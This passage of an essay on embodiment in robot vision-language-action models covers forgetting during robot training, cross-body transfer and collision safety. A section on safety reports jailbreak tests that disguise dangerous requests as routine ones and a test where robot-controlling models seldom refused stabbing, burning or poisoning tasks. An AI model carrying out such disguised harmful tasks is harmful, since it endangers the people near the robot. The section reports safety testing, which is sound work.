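Tendon lengths could reveal a contact indirectly. If a torque that usually shortens a tendon by 20 mm shortens it by only 12 mm, something is probably in the way. To detect this, a model needs its earlier commands as input, which Liu and colleagues' model doesn't receive. Force sensors would make the contact easier to detect and could also measure how hard the robot was pressing. Liu and colleagues mention an octopus-inspired arm from 2026 that has touch sensors along its length and grasps objects under water, though it wasn't built to follow spoken or written instructions.

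Without such signals, a soft body can do more of the control while the model gets less information about it. If the fingers correct every grasp that is 8 mm off, the model may never receive evidence that its aim is poor. In Liu and colleagues' most successful runs, the model had issued its last command before the real robot moved.

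## What robot training changes in a pretrained model

A body can have a lasting effect on a network only by changing the network's weights, no matter how much of the robot's control the body handles. Robot training does change the weights, but the sceptic about OpenVLA thinks this only adds an output to a model that still processes cups and shelves as before.

### How an error in movement reaches the vision-language model

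In training, a VLA predicts a movement, and a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the demonstrated one. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate the gradient, which shows how each weight should change to reduce the loss. Unless the developers block the gradient, an 8 mm error in the gripper's position also alters the layers that recognise the cup.

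Robot training may change a pretrained model in useful ways, as when OpenVLA's vision encoder picked up spatial detail it had apparently lacked. But the movement loss doesn't penalise the network for forgetting what it learned from the web. *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that simply attaching an action output to a VLM and training on robot data often causes severe "weight drift", which erodes the model's earlier abilities. This erosion is usually called catastrophic forgetting.

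Training a pretrained model only on movement can make it worse at language. Suppose a network has a single weight w, with a language loss of (w − 1)² and a movement loss of (w − 3)². Pretraining has set w to 1, where the language loss is 0. Training on movement alone takes w to 3, which raises the language loss to 4. Real networks have billions of weights, so there are usually settings that serve both tasks well, but training on movement alone doesn't favour them.

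Developers have three main remedies. One is to freeze the VLM and train only the new parts. In the example, w stays at 1 and a new output layer learns to multiply by 3. This works if the VLM's internal states already contain the information the movement requires, but if they don't record the angle of a cup's handle, no output layer can recover it. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence found in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) that a frozen VLM was a poor basis for robot control.

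Co-training mixes web data with the robot data, so that each update reduces a combined loss:

total loss = loss on web data + λ × loss on movement

With λ = 1, the single weight settles at 2, where each loss is 1. A larger λ gives movement more influence.

The third remedy, *knowledge insulation*, suits VLAs with a separate action expert, such as π0. The expert starts with random weights, so the gradients it sends back to the VLM are mostly noise at first. Driess and colleagues blocked these gradients while training the VLM on web data and on predicting the same robot movements as compressed tokens. The resulting policies learned faster and followed instructions better than those trained without the block.

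The remedies affect embodiment differently. A frozen VLM is weakly embodied however well the arm works, because robot training has not changed it. A co-trained VLM can keep what it knew and still learn from the robot. "Insulation" is a slightly misleading name for what Driess and colleagues did, because their VLM was shielded from the action expert but not from the robot's movements. It still learned from those through movement tokens, which were its only source of information about them.

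Forgetting is a lasting change that robot training causes, but it doesn't make a model strongly embodied either, because losing an ability while learning to control a robot is different from having that ability shaped by the robot's body.

### A vision-language model before and after robot training

Zhai and colleagues at X Square Robot object that insulation ties language too loosely to movement and that insulated models do badly at actions outside what the VLM already knew, but they did not measure either effect. Their own model, WALL-OSS, has one set of layers for vision and language and another for actions, and the two exchange information through attention, which lets a network combine different parts of its input. They first trained the VLM to answer questions about robot scenes and to predict movement tokens. Then they froze it while a new flow-matching output learned to generate movements.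 Finally, they unfroze the VLM and trained everything together, since gradients from the new output were no longer noise.

They also compared WALL-OSS with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the VLM they had started from. They showed both models frames from robot videos and had people judge the answers.

| Task | Original VLM | WALL-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a described object | 46.1% | 91.6% |
| Describe the scene | 57.7% | 87.6% |
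| Propose the next action | 59.8% | 69.0% |

The robot's arm often caused the original model to point to the wrong place, and the model's descriptions included things that weren't there. None of the three tasks involves moving a robot, so the training did more than add a movement output.

It's less clear that learning to move caused the improvement. The frames came from the company's own robot recordings, and the training had included automatically generated questions about such recordings, including some about locating objects and planning the next step. Part of the training therefore closely resembled the test. A copy of the VLM trained on the questions but not on the movements would show how much the movements contributed. Testing both models on ordinary photographs of kitchens would show whether WALL-OSS had learned something about cups or mainly about images from a robot's camera.

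The smallest gain was in planning, where both models tended to misidentify the stage a task had reached. This fits poorly with the expectation that experience of acting improves planning most.

### What the inner layers encode

Researchers can also study a network's internal states with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from those states, such as whether the bowl is on the plate. Lu, Li and colleagues used probes on OpenVLA in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025). The probes identified the states of objects and of the robot's actions with over 90% accuracy in most layers. The researchers had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but they found no such order.

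The result is evidence against the view that one part of the network understands the scene and a thin final layer turns that understanding into movement. But a probe can detect facts that the network never uses, and the original VLM might already have encoded many of the same facts about objects.

Kachaev and colleagues found in *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) that plain training on robot actions degraded the model's visual representations over the course of training. Keeping those representations close to the ones in a separate, fixed vision model reduced the damage and helped the policy in unfamiliar scenes. So the sceptic is wrong that the network goes on processing cups exactly as before. But some of the change is a loss of visual ability, which does not give the model a better understanding of cups.

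### Counting balls with a robot arm

At first sight, a much smaller network provides a cleaner test of whether a body can help form a concept. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, 2026), a robot arm with a camera on its wrist visited between one and ten coloured balls in turn. At each ball, the network received a picture and the angles of two joints. It had to predict the joint angles and, at the end, give the number of balls. Part of the network had already learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs.

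Trained on 94 sequences, a tenth of the data, this network counted correctly 96.8% of the time. A network with the same pretrained vision but no joint signals scored 60.6%, and the best vision-only network, which had no pretraining, scored 77.9%. Pretraining therefore helped the network that received joint signals but hurt the vision-only networks. With all the data, the gap nearly closed, with this network scoring 100% and the best vision-only network 97.6%.

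Shangguan and colleagues then shuffled the joint signals among the training sequences, so that the arm's recorded positions no longer matched the pictures. The network predicted joint angles less accurately but still counted correctly 96.6% of the time. They conclude that the body helps by giving the network an extra task that keeps its learning orderly, not by providing information about number.

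If so, this is a thin kind of embodiment. Joint signals from the wrong sequence helped as much as those from the right one, so the network didn't learn to count from what its arm was doing.

The embodied network's advantage may come entirely from its recurrent memory rather than its arm. It was the only network with such a memory, which updates with each new picture. Because a sequence with seven balls contained seven pictures, it could have learned to count pictures without recognising any balls. The vision-only networks couldn't do this because they used either the last picture or an average of all the pictures, and an average of seven looks much like an average of three. A network with the same memory but no joint signals would show whether the body adds anything. Another that received only blank pictures would show whether seeing the balls matters.

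Shangguan and colleagues also point out that the network learned small numbers before large ones, as children do, even when training began with the large ones. They acknowledge that the data may be partly responsible, since it contained 405 sequences with one ball and only 40 with ten.

### When a sense of the body makes a policy worse

Correct signals can do harm, even though the shuffled ones did not. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), Zhao, Lu and colleagues removed the robot's readings of its own position from the input. Their policies acted on images from two wide-angle wrist cameras and output movements relative to the gripper's current position. When the height of the work surface changed, the average success rate rose from 0% with the readings to 85% without them. When objects moved sideways, it rose from 6% to 64%.

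The likely reason is that the arm's position readings allow a shortcut. If every cup in the demonstrations stands on the same table, a policy can learn to close the gripper whenever the arm reaches a certain position. On a table 10 cm higher, the arm then still aims for the cup's old position. Without the readings, the policy has to find the cup in the picture.

On the representational view, the policies with the readings were not better embodied, because they used the extra data about their bodies to look up the next step in a memorised movement, not to predict the effects of their commands. The other policies still received some information about their bodies, since a wrist camera moves with the arm and usually has the gripper in view. Vision would be a poor substitute for joint and force readings, though, in a task such as pressing a plug into a socket.

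### Policies that ignore the instruction

A trained model can also repeat a memorised movement instead of following the instruction. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and many VLAs complete more than 90% of them. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and success rates fell as low as 0%. Some models still made the grasping movement when an irrelevant object had replaced the target, and some produced the same movements when the instruction was gibberish.

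*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports similar results. Changing the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting posture cut success rates from 95% to below 30%, while changing the wording of instructions had little effect because the models largely ignored it. The posture result is more relevant to embodiment, because a model that had learned how its arm works should still have succeeded when the elbow started a little higher.

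These results reflect the design of LIBERO as much as the abilities of VLAs. In many LIBERO tasks, the arrangement of objects shows what the robot should do, so a policy can succeed in training without using the instruction. Zhai and colleagues tested WALL-OSS on a real robot with instructions it had no task-specific training for. On average, it completed 85% of each task with familiar objects and 61% with new ones. When it failed, it had usually placed its gripper slightly wrong and had seldom misunderstood which object was meant.

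Knowledge from the web can survive robot training and guide movement, but the training data has to make it useful. If the data contains only the instruction "put the cup on the shelf" in a room with one cup and one shelf, the robot can learn the task without using any knowledge of what a cup is.

### The kitten that was carried

Hoffmann and Patni's comparison of imitation-trained robots with a carried kitten refers to a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in darkness except for sessions in pairs on a kind of carousel. One kitten walked in a harness, and its movements pushed and turned a small gondola carrying the other, so both had much the same view.

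Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens could use their sight to guide their bodies. When lowered towards a surface, only the kittens that had walked stretched out their paws to meet it. On a glass-covered platform with a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other, the walkers always stepped down on the shallow side, while the carried kittens chose each side about equally often. Held and Hein concluded that an animal needs to experience the visual effects of its own movements. Richard Walk and colleagues later questioned this, reporting that kittens prevented from walking could learn to avoid the deep side if they had moving toy cars to watch. Some of the carried kittens' trouble may therefore have been inattention.

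A VLA trained on teleoperated data resembles the carried kitten because somebody else chose every movement in the recordings. If the network predicts a bad movement during training, no robot arm carries it out, so the network receives no image of the result, such as a cup falling over.

But the recordings also pair each picture with the command that came next, and often with the joint positions, so a network with a suitable memory could learn how a command changes the view. The carried kitten lacked this pairing because it saw the room turn without having made the movements that turned it.

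The recordings mostly lack the kinds of mistakes the network itself makes. Skilled operators rarely let a cup slip, so the data has few examples of catching one. Suppose the network has a 1% chance at each step of making an error it can't correct. Its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it had learned to recover from nine in ten of those errors, the chance would be about 90%.

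The end of the kitten experiment is encouraging for pretrained robots. After two days of running around freely in a lit room, the carried kittens also passed the tests. Passive experience had left them without a skill, but they could still learn it. Bakshi's objection to learning language before movement would be stronger if they hadn't been able to.

### Learning from a robot's own attempts

Some VLAs now also learn from their own attempts at a task. In *π\*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence let a VLA attempt tasks on real robots, with people stepping in to correct some of its mistakes. A second network learned to estimate how much longer each attempt would take. Suppose it estimates 40 seconds, and five seconds later it estimates 25. The robot is now ten seconds ahead of the first estimate, so the training program labels those five seconds of movement as better than expected. The VLA trains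 on both good and bad movements with their labels, and at run time the developers ask it for good ones. On some of the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding laundry, the robots completed more than twice as much work per hour and failed about half as often.

Practice can also produce movements that no demonstration contained. In *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), Li, Zuo and colleagues trained a VLA by trial and error in simulation. In one task, the demonstrations showed an arm grasping a can and setting it down beside a pot. The policy learned to push the can across the table instead, which was easier and earned the same reward. Hoffmann and Patni hoped reinforcement learning would allow this kind of discovery.

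Robots still need far more practice than animals. In The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, says that robots learn much less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

A VLA that practices on its own body has a better claim to strong embodiment than one trained by imitation, because what it learns depends on what its arm can do. But a success rate doesn't show whether the policy that pushes the can has learned that cans slide or only a movement that works in that task. To help distinguish the two, researchers could ask the model, before and after practice, which objects on a table would be easier to push than to lift.

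### Do rules learned in words govern movement?

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but a robot built on such a model may not inherit this caution. A chatbot can refuse in words, but RT-2 could output only movements while the robot was running, so it could have refused only by keeping still or moving away. Demonstrations seldom teach this, because operators normally do what the instruction asks. Even if a VLM's internal states encode that a request is dangerous, the part that generates movement may never have learned to stop in response.

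The safety results that Google DeepMind published with its latest VLA don't settle the matter, because the jailbreak scores are for other models, not the VLA that moves the arms. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the VLA as an advance in safety as well as dexterity and reliability. The most striking score is 99.5% resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon achieved that score, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model.

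It's also unclear which test produced them. On the same day, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred prompts that disguise dangerous requests as routine ones. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) treats 99.5% as Argon's score on that test, but EconoTimes reports that the company did not say the figure came from it.

Google DeepMind's designs don't depend on the VLA to refuse unsafe actions. In the pilot it described for Gemini Robotics 2.5, a reasoning model kept track of the work while the VLA controlled the arms and hands. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions that involve the VLA and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In such a system, the reasoning model applies the rules it learned in words to a request before the VLA moves the robot.

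A checkpoint of this kind can stop a robot from bringing a knife to a toddler, provided the reasoning model recognises the knife and the toddler. It is less useful when the danger lies in how the robot moves. "Hand her the cup" is a harmless request, but the arm may swing too fast or tip hot tea over her. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends combining a VLA with both a reasoning model and hardware-specific low-level controllers that avoid collisions and limit force. Google DeepMind's models can also stop work when a person comes near, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

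Results from systems without a separate checkpoint are poor. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which the group Robocurve gave five deliberately hazardous tasks to three models controlling real two-armed robots. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials. One model refusing one task accounted for 20 of those refusals, leaving two in the other 280 trials. If every model attempted every task equally often, that model refused that task every time. In trials without a refusal, the robot didn't necessarily do harm, since it may have tried and failed.

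Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because two of the three models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, are general models that also work as chatbots, and connecting them to a robot doesn't change their weights. Bhamidipaty and colleagues conclude from their simulations that tests in text alone can substantially overestimate how safely a model will behave in a robot. Knowledge insulation might keep a VLM's safety training intact, but the model can still fail to apply that training when it controls an arm. Developers therefore have to test refusals with the robot running, and repeat the tests after any further robot training. Limits on speed and force are more dependable outside the network, where prompts and further training can't change them.

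## Whether skills survive a change of body

Engineers can test whether what a network learned on one robot is specific to that robot's body by moving the network to a different one. If a particular arm has shaped how the network perceives and plans, the network should perform worse with a new arm, but if the body is only an interface, like a keyboard, engineers should be able to replace it with little loss in performance.

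Changing the body is a weaker test than it looks. A skill can come from experience with one machine and still carry over to another, just as people who learn to drive in one car can usually drive a different one. A robot can also fail on a new arm only because the arm takes commands in a different format, much as a typist makes mistakes on an unfamiliar keyboard layout. The result of a swap therefore means little unless we know how much information about the body the model received.

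Most of this research builds on Open X-Embodiment, the 2023 project that pooled about a million recorded episodes. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, report that the project's RT-1-X model beat models built for individual robots on the smaller datasets, and that RT-2-X extended the gains. The robots in those tests were also in the training data, so the results show that one robot can learn from another's recordings, but not that a policy can control a robot absent from its training data. He and Xu found fewer tests of that kind, and most of the policies tested still needed some recordings from the new robot.

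### Hiding the body from the model, or showing it

A six-joint arm and a seven-joint arm can't use the same list of joint angles, so engineers need another way for one model to command both.

| Method | How one model serves two arms | Hidden or shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gripper pose | The model outputs where the gripper should go, and each robot's software works out the joint angles | Hides the arm, though a camera may still show it |
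| Padded joint vector | The model always outputs, say, 16 numbers, and a robot with fewer joints ignores the rest | Shows the body, but only through which numbers are in use |
| Body description | The model receives facts about each joint, such as its range, as an extra input | Shows the body explicitly |
| Body-shaped network | Engineers connect the parts of the network in the same pattern as the limbs | Shows the body through the network's structure |
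| Latent actions | The model outputs a code for a change in the scene, and a small decoder for each robot turns it into joint commands | Aims to hide the body, though the code may keep traces of it |

Padding is simple, but numbers in the same position can control unrelated movements on different robots. The third number might bend the elbow of one arm and twist the forearm of another. As a compromise, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Scaling*, use the same positions for all their robots' gripper commands, because they mean much the same on any robot. Arms with different joints get separate positions.

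Latent actions are learned from video. One network compares two frames and compresses the change between them into a short code, and a second network learns to predict the later frame from the earlier one and the code. Neither network needs a record of the commands that moved the robot, so videos of people can also serve as training data. Ideally, the same code comes to represent "the hand moves towards the cup" whichever arm is in the video.

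### From a UR3 arm to a Flexiv arm

Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs are Native Action Models*, fine-tuned a VLM on a six-joint UR3 arm, with 30 demonstrations for each of six tasks, then moved it to a seven-joint Flexiv arm without retraining it. Software draws three axes onto the wrist camera's image, starting at the gripper's working point, and measures the distance to the nearest surface ahead. The VLM then writes its command as ordinary text. For example, the direction (0.40, −0.10, 0.91) and a distance of 6 cm move the gripper about 5.5 cm forward, 2.4 cm along one sideways axis and 0.6 cm in the negative direction along the other. Conventional software converts the command into six joint angles for the UR3 or seven for the Flexiv.

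Each robot made 30 attempts at each task. The average success rate was 63.9% on the UR3 (115 of 180 attempts) and 62.2% on the Flexiv (112 of 180). The hardest task was hanging a cup on a peg, which the UR3 did 11 times and the Flexiv 12. A sample of this size could have missed a real loss of up to about ten percentage points, but it would have revealed a much larger one.

The result fits the interface view, but it fits equally well with Hoffmann and Patni's complaint that an abstraction layer hides the body. Both arms carried the same gripper and started with it in the same pose, and the team left out the external camera, which would probably have shown the arm. The model therefore had much more information about the hand than about the arm, which was the only part that changed. The information about the hand mattered. In a separate experiment, where the VLM attempted easier tasks without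 fine-tuning, removing either the drawn axes or the distance cut its success rate from 79.4% to zero.

He and Xu describe a similar pattern in navigation, where policies transfer better to unfamiliar robots than they do in manipulation. A navigation model outputs only waypoints or the speed of the whole robot, and each robot's own controller handles the differences between wheels, legs and rotors. They found only a few systems that succeeded at manipulation on an unfamiliar arm without new data, each on a few pairs of arms. They found no independent replication of any of the 185 transfer claims they graded.

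### Changing the gripper instead

Skills seem to transfer less well to a new gripper than to a new arm. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, pretrained VLAs on three arms in simulated kitchens and then gave them 50 human demonstrations per task on each new robot. Two of the new robots used the same Panda arm, one with a gripper from the pretraining data and the other with the Panda's own gripper.

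With the familiar gripper, the best policies often matched or beat policies pretrained on the Panda itself, though they had over three times as much pretraining data. With the unfamiliar gripper, they fell well behind. The arm was new in both cases, so the gripper probably explains the difference. The unfamiliar gripper may have touched objects differently, or it may only have looked different.

Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026), in *Cloak*, provide evidence that a robot's appearance matters. They mask the gripper in the wrist camera's image so that the model never sees it. After training with a single two-finger gripper, their VLA worked without new data on another gripper, another arm and a five-fingered hand. This is useful engineering, but it is also the clearest case of hiding a body from a model. A hand that follows a policy for two fingers presumably opens and closes much like a gripper,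 which wastes most of what the other fingers could do. To use such a hand fully, a model needs a different set of commands. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) names this as a limit of its own method, which reuses recordings from other robots. The method requires both robots to share one set of gripper commands, and would need some kind of translator between a gripper and a dexterous hand.

### Two robots that exchange tasks

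Hoffmann and Patni argued that one model can run many robots because gripper coordinates hide the differences between them. In *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision*, Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the one needed to test this. They used two simulated two-armed robots, each of which demonstrated three tasks, 50 times per task. They trained one policy on all the demonstrations, then had each robot attempt the three tasks that only the other had demonstrated.

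| What the policy outputs | Success on the robot's own tasks | Success on the other robot's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Padded joint positions | 53.7% | 24.0% |
| Gripper movements | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| Latent actions learned from video alone | 62.7% | 36.0% |
| Latent actions, with similar codes for similar gripper movements | 69.3% | 61.3% |

A variant of the last method reached 63.3% on the other robot's tasks. Switching from joint positions to gripper movements raised success on those tasks by only two points, which counts against the idea that gripper coordinates alone explain why pooling works. They may still have helped somewhat. The policy with gripper movements was worse on the robots' own tasks, but it kept 63% of its success when the robots swapped tasks, compared with 45% for joint positions. The experiment also used only two robots, which were fairly similar.

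The best latent actions succeeded because training deliberately pushed them to hide differences between bodies. The loss rewarded similar codes whenever two grippers moved alike, even if the grippers belonged to different robots. Adding wrist cameras to the networks that learn the codes raised success on a robot's own tasks slightly, to 71.3%, but lowered success on the other robot's tasks to 46.0%. One plausible explanation is that the extra views contained details specific to each body, which helped with that robot's tasks but were misleading for the other's.

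Alvarez and colleagues then tried a third robot, a pair of UR5 arms that they hadn't used in training. They trained only a new decoder for it. When they turned recorded UR5 movements into codes and back into commands, the robot completed three of six attempts at two simple tasks, so the codes could describe its movements to some extent. But when the policy had to choose the codes itself, the robot failed all 300 attempts. Shared codes for movement aren't enough if the policy can't act on images of an unfamiliar robot, although the experiment doesn't prove that the robot's appearance caused the failures.

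### Experience from two robots, used on a third

Researchers can also let a model practice on the new robot, then measure whether training on earlier bodies left it better prepared. Yang and colleagues built VLAct by training a VLM on recordings from a one-armed Franka and a two-armed AgileX. They then fine-tuned it on simulated tasks for the GR-1, a humanoid absent from those recordings. VLAct succeeded 54.0% of the time, compared with 48.8% for a VLM given the same fine-tuning without the earlier robot training.

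This result fits neither of the simple predictions about swaps. Training on the first two robots had a lasting effect on the network, but the effect helped with a body quite unlike theirs. It was also limited to part of the network, because the team froze the vision encoder and the lower half of the language layers during that training. If the training changed how VLAct processes a cup, it did so only in the later stages.

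With a fifth of the GR-1 data, VLAct still reached 49.5%, slightly more than the other VLM reached with all of it. VLAct lost only 4.5 points from this cut in data, and the other VLM might lose equally little, so comparing both at 20% would give a fairer estimate of the data saved than the fivefold reduction this result suggests. On RoboDojo, whose robot was also missing from the earlier recordings, VLAct ranked sixth of 35 policies in August 2026 with a success rate of 7.6%, so a policy that is well prepared for a new body can still be far from mastering it.

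### Giving the policy a description of its body

Some engineers have tried wiring the network to match the robot's body. In NerveNet (2018), each part of the network handles one part of the robot and exchanges messages only with its neighbours. On a two-legged robot, a message from one foot to the other takes six steps, up through the shin, thigh and trunk and down the other leg. In 2021 Kurin and colleagues compared such networks with a transformer that lets information pass directly between any two limbs. The transformer did as well or better, and they attributed the older design's weakness to these long relays. He and Xu regard this as the sharpest negative result in the area. It is a reason not to copy the body's layout into the network, though it doesn't count against giving the network information about the body.

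*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) gives its policy a description of the robot's body as an input. The researchers generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, and varied their size, number of knees and range of movement. They trained a separate controller for each robot by reinforcement learning, then trained one policy to imitate the controllers of 817 of them. The policy receives a description of each joint and its current sensor readings, and returns one command per joint. The same weights can therefore run a robot with any number of joints.

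The team tested the policy on robots it had not trained on. As they increased the number of training bodies from 5% of the set to all of it, the average reward rose from 18 to nearly 30. Collecting more data from the same 5% soon stopped helping. For robots with four or six legs, the benefit of adding bodies of the same class levelled off at around 100, while humanoids kept improving.

The policy then controlled two real robots it had not been trained on, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the H1 humanoid. Both walked without retraining, though the H1 walked less well. When the team restricted the movement of one of the Go2's rear knees, the robot kept that leg further back and walked with a steady limp.

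This is better evidence than the swap from the UR3 to the Flexiv that a model can take account of its body, because the policy commands the joints directly, with no other software hiding them. But the evidence is much narrower. The robots only had to walk, mostly on flat surfaces, and the training set included robots of similar design. Engineers also supply the file that describes the body to the policy, and the policy had trained on robots with restricted joints, so the limp doesn't show that it discovered the fault by itself.

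### Policies that infer their body from its movements

Other controllers work without such a file. He and Xu describe legged robots whose policies estimate current conditions from the robots' recent movements. One such method, rapid motor adaptation, lets a four-legged Unitree A1 adjust within a fraction of a second without changing the policy's weights. The same approach could reveal damage that no description mentions, such as a jammed knee that stops at 10 degrees every time the policy commands 40.

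The company Skild AI claims that its controller can adjust to damaged and unfamiliar robots. The A1 policy is a more modest example, since it adapts one type of robot to changing conditions and doesn't have to identify what kind of body it has. If Skild AI's claim is right, its controller would be sensitive to whatever body it runs without being tied to a particular one. On the representational view, this would be a good form of embodiment, because the controller would use the effects of its own commands to determine what its body can do. A supporter of the interface view could answer that the intelligence is still in the model, which merely identifies each new device very quickly.

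A policy can also adjust quickly to a new body and still be shaped by an earlier one. Most people learn to use crutches within a day, but years of walking on two legs still affect how they use them.

### A swap that could tell the explanations apart

When a robot does worse after a change of body, the model may be unfamiliar with the new body, or the new body may be worse at the task. Training two copies of the same model would separate these possibilities. Suppose engineers have two versions of an arm that look alike and accept the same commands, one with stiff joints and one with springy joints. They train one copy of the model on each arm, with the same tasks and the same number of demonstrations, and test both copies on both arms. The results might be as follows.

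| | Tested on the stiff arm | Tested on the springy arm |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the stiff arm | 80% | 55% |
| Trained on the springy arm | 65% | 70% |

The first copy scores 25 points lower on the springy arm than on the stiff one. Even the copy trained on the springy arm scores only 70% there, so 10 of the 25 points reflect a harder body and 15 reflect unfamiliarity. The copy trained on the stiff arm also leads by 15 points on that arm. If only the difficulty of the arm mattered, both copies would score the same on each arm. Yi and colleagues did not train a copy on the Flexiv, so nobody knows whether 62.2% is close to the best their method could do with that arm.

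The engineers would then repeat the experiment with position commands, which leave the arm's own controller to correct for springy joints, and with torque commands, which leave that to the model. They would also give the model a memory of its recent attempts and let it try several times with its weights frozen. Each explanation predicts a different result:

- **The body is an interface.** Neither copy has an advantage on its own arm, whichever kind of command it uses.
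- **Other software hid the body.** Each copy has an advantage on its own arm with torque commands, but not with position commands.
- **The model is sensitive to bodies in general.** The advantage appears at first but fades over a few attempts.
- **The skill belongs to one body.** The advantage remains after many attempts.

A lasting advantage could still be only a habit of movement. To test whether the arm also affected the model's judgement, the engineers could disconnect both copies from their robots, show them the same photographs and ask which objects their robot could lift without its arm sagging. If only the copy from the springy arm answered that a full jug was too heavy, the arm would have shaped its judgement as well as its movements. This test requires models that can still answer questions after robot training, and questions that were not in either copy's training data.

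### Whether a safety test on one body holds for another

Hiding the robot's body from a policy makes skills easier to transfer but can make the robot more dangerous. In *EmbodiSteer*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained policies on demonstrations by a simulated gripper with no arm attached, then ran them on nine simulated arms. The robots succeeded in 90.0% of attempts without obstacles. With obstacles that the demonstrations hadn't included, they succeeded in 35.7% of attempts and hit something in 57.6%.

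The same thing happened on two real arms, with policies trained on demonstrations from a hand-held gripper. The arms succeeded in 49 of 60 attempts without obstacles. With obstacles, they succeeded in 25 of 60 and collided in 58. At least 23 of the successful attempts therefore included a collision, which a test that recorded only task success would have missed.

A policy of this kind chooses a path for the gripper but not for the elbow and forearm. Wang and colleagues' method, EmbodiSteer, uses the arm's geometry and the obstacles' positions to adjust each movement while the policy is generating it. On the real arms, it cut collisions to 4 in 60 and raised successes to 47, without retraining. Part of the improvement may come from the obstacles' positions rather than the arm's geometry, since the original policy received neither.

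A collision test on one arm is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both grippers follow the same path. A limit on the gripper's speed may not protect someone standing beside a seven-joint arm, because the elbow can swing while the gripper stays still. The energy of an impact also depends on mass (½mv²), so at 1 m/s an arm with 2 kg of moving parts carries 1 joule and an arm with 6 kg carries 3. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that movements that look similar can have different consequences on contact, and recommends testing safety again after a transfer. It also asks developers to report whether they recalibrated or fine-tuned the model for the new body.

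Refusals should carry over to a new body better than collision results. A model that refuses to bring a toddler a knife will probably still refuse if its arm gains a joint, because its weights haven't changed. But a camera in a new position may not show the toddler, and fine-tuning for the new body could weaken the refusal. Developers can start from the old robot's refusal results and check them on the new one, but they have to measure collisions and contact forces again on every body.

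## Current robots judged by the criteria

Changing a robot's body is one of the tests that follow from the four views. Roboticists in Brooks's tradition would also measure how much the body contributes to the robot's behavior, and enactivists would ask whether anything can be bad for the robot itself. Together, the views give six questions to ask about a robot.

| Question | Who asks it | What would answer it |
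|---|---|---|
| 1. Does its body do part of the control? | Roboticists | Send the same commands to a stiff and a springy version of the body and compare the results |
| 2. Does it move in order to perceive? | Roboticists, and O'Regan and Noë | Hide the cup behind a vase and see whether the robot moves its camera before it reaches |
| 3. Did it learn from the results of its own actions? | Roboticists, including supporters of "baby" robots | Check whether its training included its own attempts |
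| 4. Does it use a learned model of its own body? | Supporters of the representational view | Push the cup during one movement and the arm during another, and see whether the robot corrects for each differently |
| 5. Does a change of body cost it skill until it relearns? | Supporters of the interface view, who expect little loss | Train one copy on each of two bodies and test both copies on both |
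| 6. Does its own upkeep depend on what it does? | Enactivists | Stop it from acting and see whether it decays beyond what a recharge can fix |

For every question except the fifth, the people who ask it count a "yes" towards strong embodiment. A "yes" to the fifth is a problem for the interface view. Few developers have run these tests, so most of the answers below are inferences from how a robot was built and trained.

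The next table gives the basic facts about five systems. "Not disclosed" means that the developer's announcement or model card gives no answer.

| System | Sensors | Commands | Control rate | Training data | Bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a simulated humanoid | Head camera | Code and high-level commands | No fixed rate | Not disclosed, plus five practice episodes per task | Unitree G1 |
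| Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5 | Cameras; joint readings in the on-device version | Numbers, in an undisclosed format | Not disclosed | Text, images and robot recordings (on-device version); amount not disclosed | Apollo 2, Franka Duo and others |
| π\*0.6 | Three cameras, joint and gripper positions | Joint positions | 50 Hz | Web data, demonstrations on many robots, its own attempts | Mainly a pair of six-joint arms |
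| Helix 02 | Head and palm cameras, fingertip touch, joint readings | Joint targets for the whole body | 200 Hz, with balance at 1,000 Hz | Human movement data and simulation for balance; total not disclosed | Figure's own humanoid |
| Digit's walking controller | Joint readings, body orientation and speed; no camera | Joint positions | 50 Hz | Trial and error in simulation | Digit |

### A language model that operates a humanoid through code

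In AA-Robotics-Sim, the benchmark that GPT-6.2 Astra led, a language model practises with a simulated humanoid and keeps the notes and code it writes. The model is too slow to help with balancing, so the body can't take over much of the model's work. If a springy ankle absorbs a stumble, it helps the software that keeps the robot upright rather than the language model.

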